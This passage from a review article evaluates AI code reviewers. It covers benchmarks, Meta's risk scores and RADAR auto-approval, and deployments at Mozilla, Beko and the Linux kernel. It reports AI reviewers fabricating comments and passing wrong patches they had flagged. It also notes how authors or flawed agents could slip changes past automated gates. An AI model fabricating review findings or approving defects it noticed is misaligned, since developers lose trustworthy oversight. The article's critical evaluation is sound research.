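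CRBugBench avoids part of this problem by leaving findings about other issues unscored instead of marking them wrong. But its answer key also contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. AACR-Bench, another benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe, adds human-validated comments written by language models. This helps with valid findings that the original reviewers missed, but not with bugs that neither people nor models have found. A fault that an author has hidden well could be missing from all these benchmarks.

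### How many findings are real

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) keeps human comments as the standard but adds a category for valid findings that the humans didn't make. A judge model labels each AI comment "confirmed" if it matches a human one, "plausible" if it is correct but new, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that the reviewing model wasn't shown. Given the diff and a short summary for each of 100 pull requests, eight models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised. (The paper's abstract gives the lower end as 15%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) Between 19% and 42% of the models' comments were fabricated.

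The models that found the most issues weren't the most reliable. DeepSeek V3 found 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but 32% of its comments were fabricated. GPT-4o found 22% of the issues and fabricated 19% of its comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both measures, finding 30% of the issues and fabricating 23% of its comments.

All eight models scored lower when Kumar added material from the surrounding files and tests, so Kumar advises giving AI reviewers only the diff. That advice seems too broad. Kumar's models got a fixed prompt of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and couldn't search for anything else. The agents in CRBugBench chose what to read, and some of the bugs they found can't be confirmed from the diff alone. Kumar's results do agree with Crupi and colleagues' experience that more text in the prompt can make an older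 model's review worse.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show in *CR-Bench* how much precision depends on what counts as a real problem. They started from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects with the changes that fixed them, and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. In March 2026 they tested GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini on 174 of these pull requests. Each model reviewed every pull request once with a single prompt and once with Reflexion, a method in which the model rereads its own review and looks for bugs it missed.

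Precision was between 3% and 5% when only the known bug counted, and between 48% and 84% when any valid suggestion counted. The first range is low partly because each pull request has only one known bug. A reviewer that writes ten different comments on a pull request can't get above 10%, even if the other nine are valid.

The higher figures depend heavily on the judge. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same comments. One rated 42% of GPT-5-mini's Reflexion comments as useful, while another rated 98% as useful. The instructions encourage leniency by telling the judge to call a comment noise "only" if it is really annoying or unhelpful. Three experienced developers also disagreed when they labelled 60 comments as hits, valid suggestions or noise, with each pair agreeing on 48% to 75% of them.

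The judges agreed much more closely on whether a review had found the known bug. For the GPT-5-mini reviews just mentioned, their recall estimates ranged from 28% to 37%. Recall of known bugs is therefore the more dependable measure, though it covers less of what a reviewer does.

In this November version, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful on average. A team that judged it by whether its comments were sensible might not notice how many bugs it missed.

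In the March results, Reflexion found more bugs but made the comments less useful. With GPT-5.2, the share of useful comments fell from 84% to 66%. In November, with the same judge model, the share rose from 82% to 90%, and bug detection improved too. Pereira and colleagues now conclude that self-reflection improves both. The effect on usefulness reversed between two versions of one benchmark, so it probably depends on details of the set-up.

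Differences in the bugs, models and tools explain most of the gap between the third of bugs found in CR-Bench and the 71.9% found in CRBugBench. All the bugs in CR-Bench escaped human review, so its result should be compared with the half of CRBugBench whose bugs also escaped review, where Opus 5 found 64.2% and Opus 4.6 found 36.4%. GPT-5.2 is also an older model than Opus 5, and in CR-Bench it couldn't open other files or run code. The two benchmarks are roughly consistent for models from around the start of 2026.

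### Plausible but wrong patches

Some teams use an AI reviewer as a gate that passes or fails each change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three newer models in this role in November, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for bugs in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Using stricter tests and their own check of the labels, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

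The reviewers could read the bug report, search the code and run their own tests. Each model was tested at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Depending on the model and setting, the models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped every model. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones at each level.

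How much such a gate helps depends on how many of the patches it receives are wrong. By the researchers' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, having Opus review each patch at high effort, for about 12 cents a review, would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 17% to 9%.

The 45% may overstate Opus's error rate. Another run of Opus 5.5 assessed whether each bug report requires the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It judged that 32 of the 55 reports don't, and that only 6 clearly do. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepts 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches, or 35%, and the advantage of high over low effort is no longer statistically clear. Errors in the labels could also make the reviewers look too strict. In 18 of the 27 rejections of patches labelled correct, the reviewer pointed to a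 real defect that the project's official fix shares.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers preregistered only the Opus part of the study, publicly filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They changed 11 labels after the reviews were complete, although their main conclusions also hold with the original labels. Shen and Zhang also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every change through an AI reviewer. However, their finding that no setting is a strong gate is unlikely to help sell the tool.

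Shen and colleagues also tested whether Opus had memorized the official fixes during training. Given only the text of a bug report, it reproduced 67% of the fix's changed lines that weren't in the report. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it had memorized in full, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it had memorized in part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or the bugs with fully memorized fixes may have been harder to review. Either way, training on public code doesn't always inflate a reviewer's score the way benchmark designers usually fear.

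In many of the failures, the reviewer had noticed the defect. Across all models and settings, 290 reviews passed a wrong patch. Of these, 111 named the defect in their feedback and another 64 named part of it. Haiku at high effort passed 28 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of those reviews. The models may have judged that the bug report didn't require the missing behaviour, which is a defensible view for many of these patches. Language models also classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

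Counting these cases, the reviewers named the defect in 52% of their reviews of wrong patches but rejected the patch in only 41%, sometimes for an unrelated reason. A team that acted only on the verdict would have merged a wrong patch in each of the 111 reviews that named the defect but passed the patch. A human who read the feedback in those reviews would have known where to look.

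## Risk scores and highlighted regions in large changes

A risk model's score may be enough for a team to decide which changes need a close reading, even though the model can't identify particular defects. Meta has published several studies of one such model. The company first used it to hold back risky changes, then to highlight parts of a change for reviewers, and later to help decide which changes can skip human review.

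### How Meta scores a change

Diff Risk Score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an outage, meaning a fault serious enough for Meta to record a formal incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older is a logistic regression, a formula that combines about a dozen weighted facts about the change, such as the number of files, the author's experience and whether any of the files has caused an outage before. The formula doesn't use the code itself, so a change that only adds comments may get a high score for touching a file that has caused an outage.

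The newer version is a language model that Meta had already trained on its own code and past changes. Abreu and colleagues trained it further on examples that each contain a change's title, its test plan (the commands the author ran to check it) and its code, followed by a 1 if the change caused an outage or a 0 if it didn't. The risk score for a new change is the probability the model gives to 1 as the next token.

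Only 0.23% of the changes in the training data had caused an outage, so a model could have been accurate by always predicting 0. The researchers therefore resampled the data until one example in six was harmful. A model trained this way tends to overestimate the risk of real changes, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of an outage. Meta uses the scores to rank changes by risk. It can then hold back, for instance, the riskiest 5% at weekends and the riskiest 50% when its products are busiest.

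The researchers tested both versions on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which triggered outages. Meta investigates each outage to find what triggered it, so these labels are much more reliable than the keyword search that Rahman and colleagues used.

| Share of changes flagged | Outages caught by random flagging | By logistic regression | By the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
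| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

### Why most flagged changes are harmless

About 2 in 1,000 changes at Meta cause an outage. As an example of what the risk score should achieve, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of the harmful ones. Suppose a company with these rates makes 10,000 changes, of which 20 will cause outages. The model flags 1,000 changes and catches 12 of the 20, so its precision is 1.2%. The 9,000 unflagged changes include the other 8, or 1 in 1,125. A flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an outage as an unflagged one, even though 988 of the 1,000 flags are false alarms.

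Even a better model that caught all 20 outages would raise precision only to 2% if it still flagged 1,000 changes. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes gave a precision of about 0.7%.

Coverity found that programmers start to ignore a tool when more than about 30% of its warnings are false, and here the figure is close to 99%, so a risk score is a poor substitute for a finding. It works better where a false alarm does little harm, or where the decision depends on the low scores. Meta used to block nearly all changes to some products during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week. It now uses the score to exempt the safest ones. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, developers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". It doesn't give the number of outages.

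A risk model at Amazon's Prime Video seems to have far fewer false alarms. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. The model combines many small decision trees and uses measurements of the code, such as how deeply its conditions are nested. Part of the difference comes from the base rate, since about 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents, 25 times Meta's rate. At Meta's base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 32%.

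That would still be far better than Meta's score, but the test probably overstates the model's performance. It included only 149 risky commits, and the researchers split the data at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from commits made after the ones it was tested on. They haven't yet tried the model on live deployments. On the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few worked examples reached similar recall but a precision of only 15.7%.

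Meta also assigns an extra reviewer to high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of this practice, which ran for five weeks and divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two groups. One group had the usual review. In the other, the system added a recommended reviewer and showed authors a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk, though they could bypass it. Comments rose by 6.2% and abandoned changes by 13.1%, while the time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%.

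The trial didn't measure outages. At the rate in the 2023 test, each group would have had about 70 outages, so only a drop of roughly a third or more would have been distinguishable from chance. The lower final scores are weak evidence of safety, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge, because the score is the model's own output. A programmer can lower it by making the change safer or, perhaps, by rewording the title and test plan that the model reads.

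### Highlighting the risky part

A high score doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, try to extract this from the risk model itself, using its attention weights. These are numbers that set how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The model calculates several sets of them in parallel, in components called heads. The method has five steps:

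1. The model reads the change and produces its one-token answer, 0 or 1.
2. For each input token, the program takes the weights that link it to the answer in the model's last layer and averages them across the heads.
3. It joins tokens that belong to one word, such as the pieces of "getUserById", and averages their weights. The average over the words in a line is the line's score.
4. A hunk's score is the sum of its 20 highest-scoring lines, and a file's score is the average of its hunks. Files that look like tests get a score of zero.
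5. The review tool highlights the K highest-scoring lines, hunks or files.

This takes little extra computation, since the model calculates the weights anyway. But the fourth step adds up the weights in each hunk, so a short, dangerous edit can rank below a long, routine one. For example, twenty lines with a weight of 0.001 each add up to 0.020, while a two-line hunk with a weight of 0.004 per line gets only 0.008.

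To test the method, Liu and colleagues collected changes that had caused outages. For each one, an engineer, usually its author, marked the lines responsible, and three others checked the marks. The researchers then counted how often the highlighted code included at least one of those lines.

| Highlighted code | Changes where it includes the cause | Share of changed lines highlighted |
|---|---|---|
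| Top 10 lines | 30.76% | 7.60% |
| Top 30 lines | 53.85% | 22.8% |
| Top hunk | 30.76% | 15.37% |
| Top 2 hunks | 53.85% | 26.28% |
| Top 3 hunks | 64.38% | 38.15% |
| Top file | 50.00% | 41.90% |
| Top 3 files | 92.30% | 78.61% |

Liu and colleagues recommend the top two hunks because scattered lines are hard to understand without their surroundings. They label the middle column of their table "precision", but it measures coverage, which is closer to recall@k, not the share of highlighted hunks that were at fault.

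The paper does not report how many changes were in the test. All but one of its coverage figures match a whole number of changes out of 26, and the exception, 64.38%, differs by one digit from 17 out of 26 (65.38%). If the sample was 26 changes, the top two hunks included the cause in 14 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 35% to 71%.

Highlighting a random quarter of the lines would include a one-line cause about a quarter of the time, so the method probably beats chance. However, Liu and colleagues don't compare it with random highlighting or with picking the two largest hunks. The second comparison matters because the method tends to pick long hunks. The changes averaged only about 131 lines, so the test provides little evidence about much larger changes, where reviewers need more help.

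Every change in the test had caused an outage, but at the rates above, only about 1.2% of flagged changes would cause one. In daily use, the top two hunks would therefore contain the cause of an outage in roughly one in 150 flagged changes.

When Meta added the highlights to its review tool, 48 of the 55 responses from users were negative. People who dislike a feature may be more likely to respond, and even perfect highlights would mostly appear on harmless changes. But the 17 written complaints identified real faults in the method. It highlighted test files and automatically generated code that the filter had missed, and marked routine code instead of the edit likely to cause trouble.

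The third complaint was that a highlight may mark code that made the change look safer. An attention weight shows how much the model draws on a token, but not whether the token makes the change look riskier or safer. Suppose one hunk adds a division and another adds a check that the divisor isn't zero. If the check leads the model to rate the change as safe, the tool may highlight the check and leave the division unmarked. Liu and colleagues are looking for ways to distinguish code that raises the predicted risk from code that lowers it. They also haven't measured whether highlights help reviewers find faults, which would require a controlled experiment like the later one on highlighting security fixes.

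### Leaving parts of a change out of review

Highlighting leaves reviewers free to read the rest of the change. In *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) instead looked for parts that reviewers could skip. They worked with a German software company that had about 18 full-time developers and employed Baum part-time.

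Their method predicts review remarks instead of outages. They treated the edits that followed a review as evidence of what the reviewer had objected to, and traced each edit back to the parts of the original change that could have prompted it. An algorithm then searched about 700,000 change parts and 69,000 remarks for simple rules that would let reviewers skip many parts while missing few remarks. Developers looked at the intermediate results and steered the search towards rules they found sensible.

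Baum and colleagues tested the rules on 311 tasks completed after they had built the rules. Reviewers could have skipped about 25% of the change parts and 23% of the changed Java lines while missing about 1% of the remarks. The raw count was 12 missed remarks out of 1,940, but inspection showed that only six were real losses. The worst were three problems in customer documentation, which the rules skipped because the file had grown beyond 12,170 lines.

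Three rules that a team could write in an afternoon, without data mining, accounted for 82% of the parts saved per task. They skip changes that only affect import or package statements, changes that only affect spacing, and binary files.

Some developers accepted missing a few defects in exchange for less reading, while others objected to any rule that could in theory let a defect through. The team decided to show the classification in its review tool but not to hide anything automatically.

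Some of the rules would also be easy to exploit. One skips every part of a commit that touches at least 274 files, so an author could avoid review by making a commit large enough. The developers raised a similar concern about rules based on the day of the week, since an author could wait for the right day.

Baum and colleagues identify a further problem they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. If reviewers consistently overlook some kind of fault, the data will contain no remarks about it, and the algorithm may learn to skip the code where it occurs. Once reviewers stop reading that code, they write no remarks on it, so the rule looks correct however many faults the code contains. Diff Risk Score is less exposed to this problem because outages become visible whether or not anyone reviewed the change, but it does not account for faults that cause no outage.

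### Skipping human review altogether

Meta now lets some changes merge without human review. Adams and colleagues report that significant lines of code per change grew by 105.9% in a year for changes that people merged there. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Their system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts most changes through three main checks and sends any that fail to a human reviewer.

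RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules, and changes that a reviewer has already rejected. Much of the AI-written code comes from agents that follow "runbooks", preset instructions for a task such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and developers seldom reverted or rejected them.

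Next, the system compares the change's risk score with a threshold that depends on who or what wrote the change. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and classifies each edit as safe, such as formatting, added logging or the removal of unused code, or risky, such as logic errors or security weaknesses. It approves a change only if every edit is safe and it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated tests must also give acceptable results.

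| Source of the change | Risk score must be among the | AI reviewer reads each change | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No threshold | No | Of the script, not of each change |
| Runbook with a strong record | Safest 50% | Yes | None required |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | Yes | None required |
| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Yes | After merging, or waived under stricter criteria |

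Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One organisation effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period before merging, so that a person can still stop them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and that the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes caused 11.5% of the outages and the riskier half 88.5%. Sorting by the score alone would therefore make outages nearly eight times rarer in the safer half, even if every change were reviewed the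 same way. RADAR's thresholds are often stricter than a split into halves, and its other checks also select for safe changes.

The denominator may also make the results look better than they are. The rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, but it merged only 62% of them. If the rest never merged, they couldn't cause an incident or need reverting. The revert rate among merged changes would then be just over half the rate elsewhere instead of a third, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate elsewhere.

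A footnote about the incidents offers better evidence. Experts examined all of them and, though the wording is unclear, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any. This addresses the right question, but it depends on hindsight and on the company's own staff. A fairer test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random and that other differences could explain their results, but they still conclude that RADAR can reduce bottlenecks "without compromising production safety".

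The RADAR paper makes a similar claim about loosening the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but the paper doesn't give the earlier approval rate. Its revert and incident rates cover the whole period, so readers can't tell whether the looser threshold raised either rate.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70%. The other speed figure is a 35% fall in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review.

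Other companies have taken similar steps. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository where an agent reviews and merges most pull requests, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% have no human reviewer. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team at Anthropic that tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

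Small companies will find it hard to tell whether incidents have risen. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. If 2 in 1,000 changes caused an incident, as at Meta, 500 changes would cause no incidents about 37% of the time.

Incident rates are also a poor way to detect security flaws that an author hides on purpose, since these may cause no outage and give nobody a reason to revert the change. When PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, announced plans for its own version of RADAR, it explained that the system depends on trusting the author. It therefore limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. By November the project had put the plan into practice under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta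 Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The restriction prevents outsiders from getting automatic approval, but it doesn't protect against a maintainer's compromised account or a flawed AI agent working under a maintainer's name. Random audits of the changes that skipped human review could catch some of these cases.

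## Language-model reviewers in daily use: records and surveys

Companies that use an AI reviewer every day usually judge it by its action rate, the share of its comments that are followed by a change to the code. A comment that gets a variable renamed counts as much as one that prevents the loss of customers' data. Bugs that the tool misses don't affect the rate, so a tool that caught one bug in twenty and wrote nothing else could have an action rate of 100%.

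### How often people act on the comments

The rate also depends heavily on which comments a company counts. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) tested RevMate, an AI reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at Firefox maker Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. RevMate showed its comments only to the human reviewer, who could publish them unchanged, edit them before publishing, or reject them with a reason. Over five or six weeks, 59 reviewers used it in 587 reviews.

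| What the reviewer did with the comment | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Published it | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Didn't publish it, but found it a useful tip for the review | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Didn't publish it, but thought the author could have used it earlier | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Rejected it as trivial | 35.4% | 14.6% |
| Rejected it as incorrect | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Rejected it for another reason | 6.8% | 6.4% |
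| Opened it without judging it | – | 33.7% |
| Wasn't sure | 1.9% | 2.7% |

Olewicki and colleagues leave out the last row, which gives acceptance rates of 8.1% and 7.2%. Mozilla's version of the tool held back accepted comments until the reviewer had judged every comment, and Ubisoft's didn't. Ubisoft's lower shares of trivial and incorrect comments may therefore just mean that reviewers there skipped many of the bad ones.

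At Ubisoft, authors later revised the block of code around 73.9% of the published comments from the AI tool RevMate, compared with 73.2% of comments written by people. Olewicki and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of comment have the same impact. But the comparison covers only 69 AI comments, which a person had already selected for publication. About one in fourteen of RevMate's comments were published, so about 5% of all the comments it wrote were both published and followed by a revision.

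Reviewers at both companies accepted for publication about 18% of the suggestions to refactor code but only about 5% of the comments on how the code works. Comments on how the code works made up around four-fifths of the total. The easiest way to raise such a tool's acceptance rate would be to have it write more about names and structure and less about possible bugs.

Olewicki and colleagues also compared two versions of RevMate, one that retrieved code related to the patch and one that retrieved comments people had written on similar patches. At Ubisoft, reviewers published 8.9% of the comments from the version with past comments and 5.3% from the version with related code. But when the researchers also counted unpublished comments that reviewers found useful, the version with related code did better at both companies (29.9% against 19.9% at Mozilla, and 32.2% against 24.5% at Ubisoft).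 The past comments probably helped the model imitate what reviewers usually write, but not necessarily find problems.

The software division of Beko, a home appliance maker, recorded a much higher rate with a reviewer based on GPT-4. The reviewer posted comments on pull requests, and developers had to label each one before merging. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, examined 1,408 labelled comments from three projects. Developers had marked 73.8% as "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change. The figure was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

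These labels are hard to reconcile with the researchers' count of commits. If developers made the suggested change in 73.8% of cases, they acted on about 1,040 comments. But Cihan and colleagues found only 88 commits between the tool's comments and the first human ones, and 69 after the human comments. The tool left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, so even if each of those 157 commits had addressed that many, the total would be fewer than 600. The two counts may cover different pull requests, which could explain some of the gap. Cihan and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have chosen "resolved" for comments they hadn't acted on, since any final label would let them merge and "resolved" was the least likely to be questioned.

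The evidence from the telecoms company Ericsson is much thinner. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine experienced developers to use an in-house tool for fifteen days. Four said that it saved them time, and three found it not very effective. Only two used it regularly, and two others tried it just once. The most common complaint about unsatisfactory reviews was that they merely explained the code. Ramesh and colleagues call their surveys encouraging, which seems too positive.

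All these tools ran on models that are now several generations old. Ericsson's tests used Llama 2 and Code Llama, small open models from 2023. Recall on CRBugBench has risen so quickly that Mozilla's 8.1% is a poor guide to what reviewers would accept from a tool today. The action rate is still a flawed measure, because a better model can still get a high rate by making easy suggestions.

### Review times before and after

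Some companies also compare reviews from before and after they introduced the tool. Cihan and colleagues did this with 4,335 pull requests at Beko, 1,568 of them from after the tool was introduced. Those took 42% longer to close, on average, than the earlier ones.

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
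|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Cihan and colleagues suggest that code authors needed the extra time to deal with the tool's comments. That's plausible, since the tool wrote more than ten times as many comments as people did. But the study had no comparison group of projects without the tool, and much of its data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

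In the second project, pull requests closed in half the time and human comments fell by almost 80%. The tool may have caught the problems that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out, or reviewers may have seen that it had already commented and stopped looking, which would be crowding out. One developer at Beko worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't count the bugs that got through. The tool's effect also varied between projects, since human comments doubled in the first.

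The same ambiguity affects figures from Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer called RovoDev. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), Atlassian's own paper on RovoDev reports a 30.8% fall in the median time a pull request takes and a 35.6% fall in human-written comments, across more than 1,900 repositories. Atlassian has an interest in presenting the fall in comments as saved effort, but comments would also fall if people had begun to approve code without reading it.

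The largest before-and-after study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026. The researchers divided each project's history into three periods: before a language model first reviewed a pull request, from then until an agent first did, and from then until the end of the data. They then sorted the projects into three groups by how heavily each project used AI reviewers in each period.

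| Group | Share of projects | Pull requests with an LLM reviewer, second period | Pull requests with an agent reviewer, third period | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines: first period, and change by the third | Pull requests with a "review smell": first period, and change by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5, −2.5* | 83.8%, +2.0 points |
| Rapid adoption of language models | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4, −0.1 | 83.6%, +4.4 points* |
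| Rapid adoption of agents | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4, −4.5* | 81.0%, +2.5 points |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

By this measure, decisions became 29% faster in the first group and 43% faster in the third. Quality didn't improve in any group. Zhong and colleagues measure quality by "review smells", warning signs in how a review went, such as a delay of more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or an empty description.

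Both measures have serious problems. The speed measure divides the time by the size of the change, so a pull request that takes one day scores 10 if it has 100 lines and 5 if it has 200. If authors send larger changes, reviews will seem faster even if everyone waits as long as before. Some of the improvement is probably real, though, because the share of changes above 500 lines stayed flat, and delays of more than two days, which don't depend on size, became less common.

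The study's quality measure is weaker. It tracks review "smells", none of which counts bugs, so it provides little evidence about whether quality rose or fell. The smell that rose most was "review buddies", where one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a project sets to read everything meets that definition automatically. On average, 16% of pull requests with only human reviewers had this smell, compared with 60% of those involving language models and 53% of those involving agents. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a risk that reviews draw on too few perspectives. They may be right, but the increase doesn't show that the reviews missed more. Another smell, "lack of review", applies only if nobody but the author took part. An AI reviewer counts as a participant, so a project could stop human review entirely without triggering this smell.

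It also can't show that AI reviewers caused the faster decisions, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Developers began to write code with AI over the same years, which changed what reviewers had to read. Teams also chose which pull requests to give to agents, and they may have chosen the simple ones. The researchers controlled for the type of change, its size and the author's experience, but not for how hard the change was to understand. Most importantly, they had no comparison group of projects that never adopted AI reviewers. Awan's study of coding agents did have a comparison group, and reviews became faster there too.

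In the study's faster reviews, an agent usually commented first or several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of these, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, an agent summarised a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the fix. That reviewer may have read every line before replying, but if many reviewers rely on the summary instead, they won't read whatever it leaves out.

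### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers have argued in public over how many false alarms they should accept from Sashiko, an AI review agent with instructions written specifically for kernel code.

The announcement *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* describes a test on 1,000 recent kernel bugs whose fixes carried a "Fixes:" tag, which names the earlier change that caused the bug. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Its developers credit better models and better instructions for the gain. They did not filter the bugs first, so the set includes some that are nearly impossible to spot by reading code.

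Sashiko's documentation describes this result as in some sense already above the human level, because human reviewers had missed every bug in the set. That comparison is unfair to the humans, because a set containing only bugs they missed gives them no credit for the ones they caught. The test shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that get past the kernel's reviewers. This is more useful to know than an action rate, because each bug was important enough for somebody to fix.

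The test doesn't measure false alarms, because every change in it was faulty. According to the documentation, the false-alarm rate is well within 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks. The announcement includes a request for help with better benchmarks, such as a vetted set of fault-free changes. Replying to the announcement, one maintainer (a developer who decides what goes into a part of the kernel) said that the rate still had to come down "a fair bit", and wrote "not quite yet" about receiving the reviews by email.

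The argument grew in March 2026, when Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, proposed that contributors should have to respond to Sashiko's comments on their patches. Other maintainers objected, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, according to a summary of *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article on the Linux news site LWN. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, reports that Morton said about 60% of the reviews found actual bugs. Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment, and that the tool was too noisy for already overworked maintainers.

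Hit rates per review and per comment can differ greatly. Suppose Sashiko reviews ten patches and writes five comments on each, and six of the reviews find one real bug each. The hit rate is 60% per review, but only 6 of the 50 comments, or 12%, are right. Morton and Stoakes could therefore both be correct. Morton's per-review figure is more useful for deciding whether to open a review, and Stoakes's per-comment figure for deciding whether to make people answer every comment, as Morton had proposed.

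Other developers were more relaxed about false alarms. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN's article, pbonzini (2026) says that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He points out that maintainers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions". Sashiko found six things worth changing in one of his own sets of patches, including a few small bugs.

False alarms may also do harm beyond wasting time. In a discussion with Paf (2026, *False positive identification rate*), a commenter called iabervon argues that a wrong but convincing comment may lead an author to change correct code and introduce a bug, although people usually assume the author will ignore it. Sashiko could then catch half of the existing bugs and still leave the kernel worse off. Paf finds this overblown and has yet to see Sashiko insist on a fix and be wrong. Neither has data, but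 the kernel's developers could investigate by checking how often a change made in response to Sashiko later gets a "Fixes:" tag of its own.

### What reviewers say about the tools

Surveys and interviews can record what a company's logs don't, such as how people use an AI review. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, asked ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar to review two pull requests each. For one, an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began, while for the other it only answered questions. The researchers varied which pull request went with which version of the assistant.

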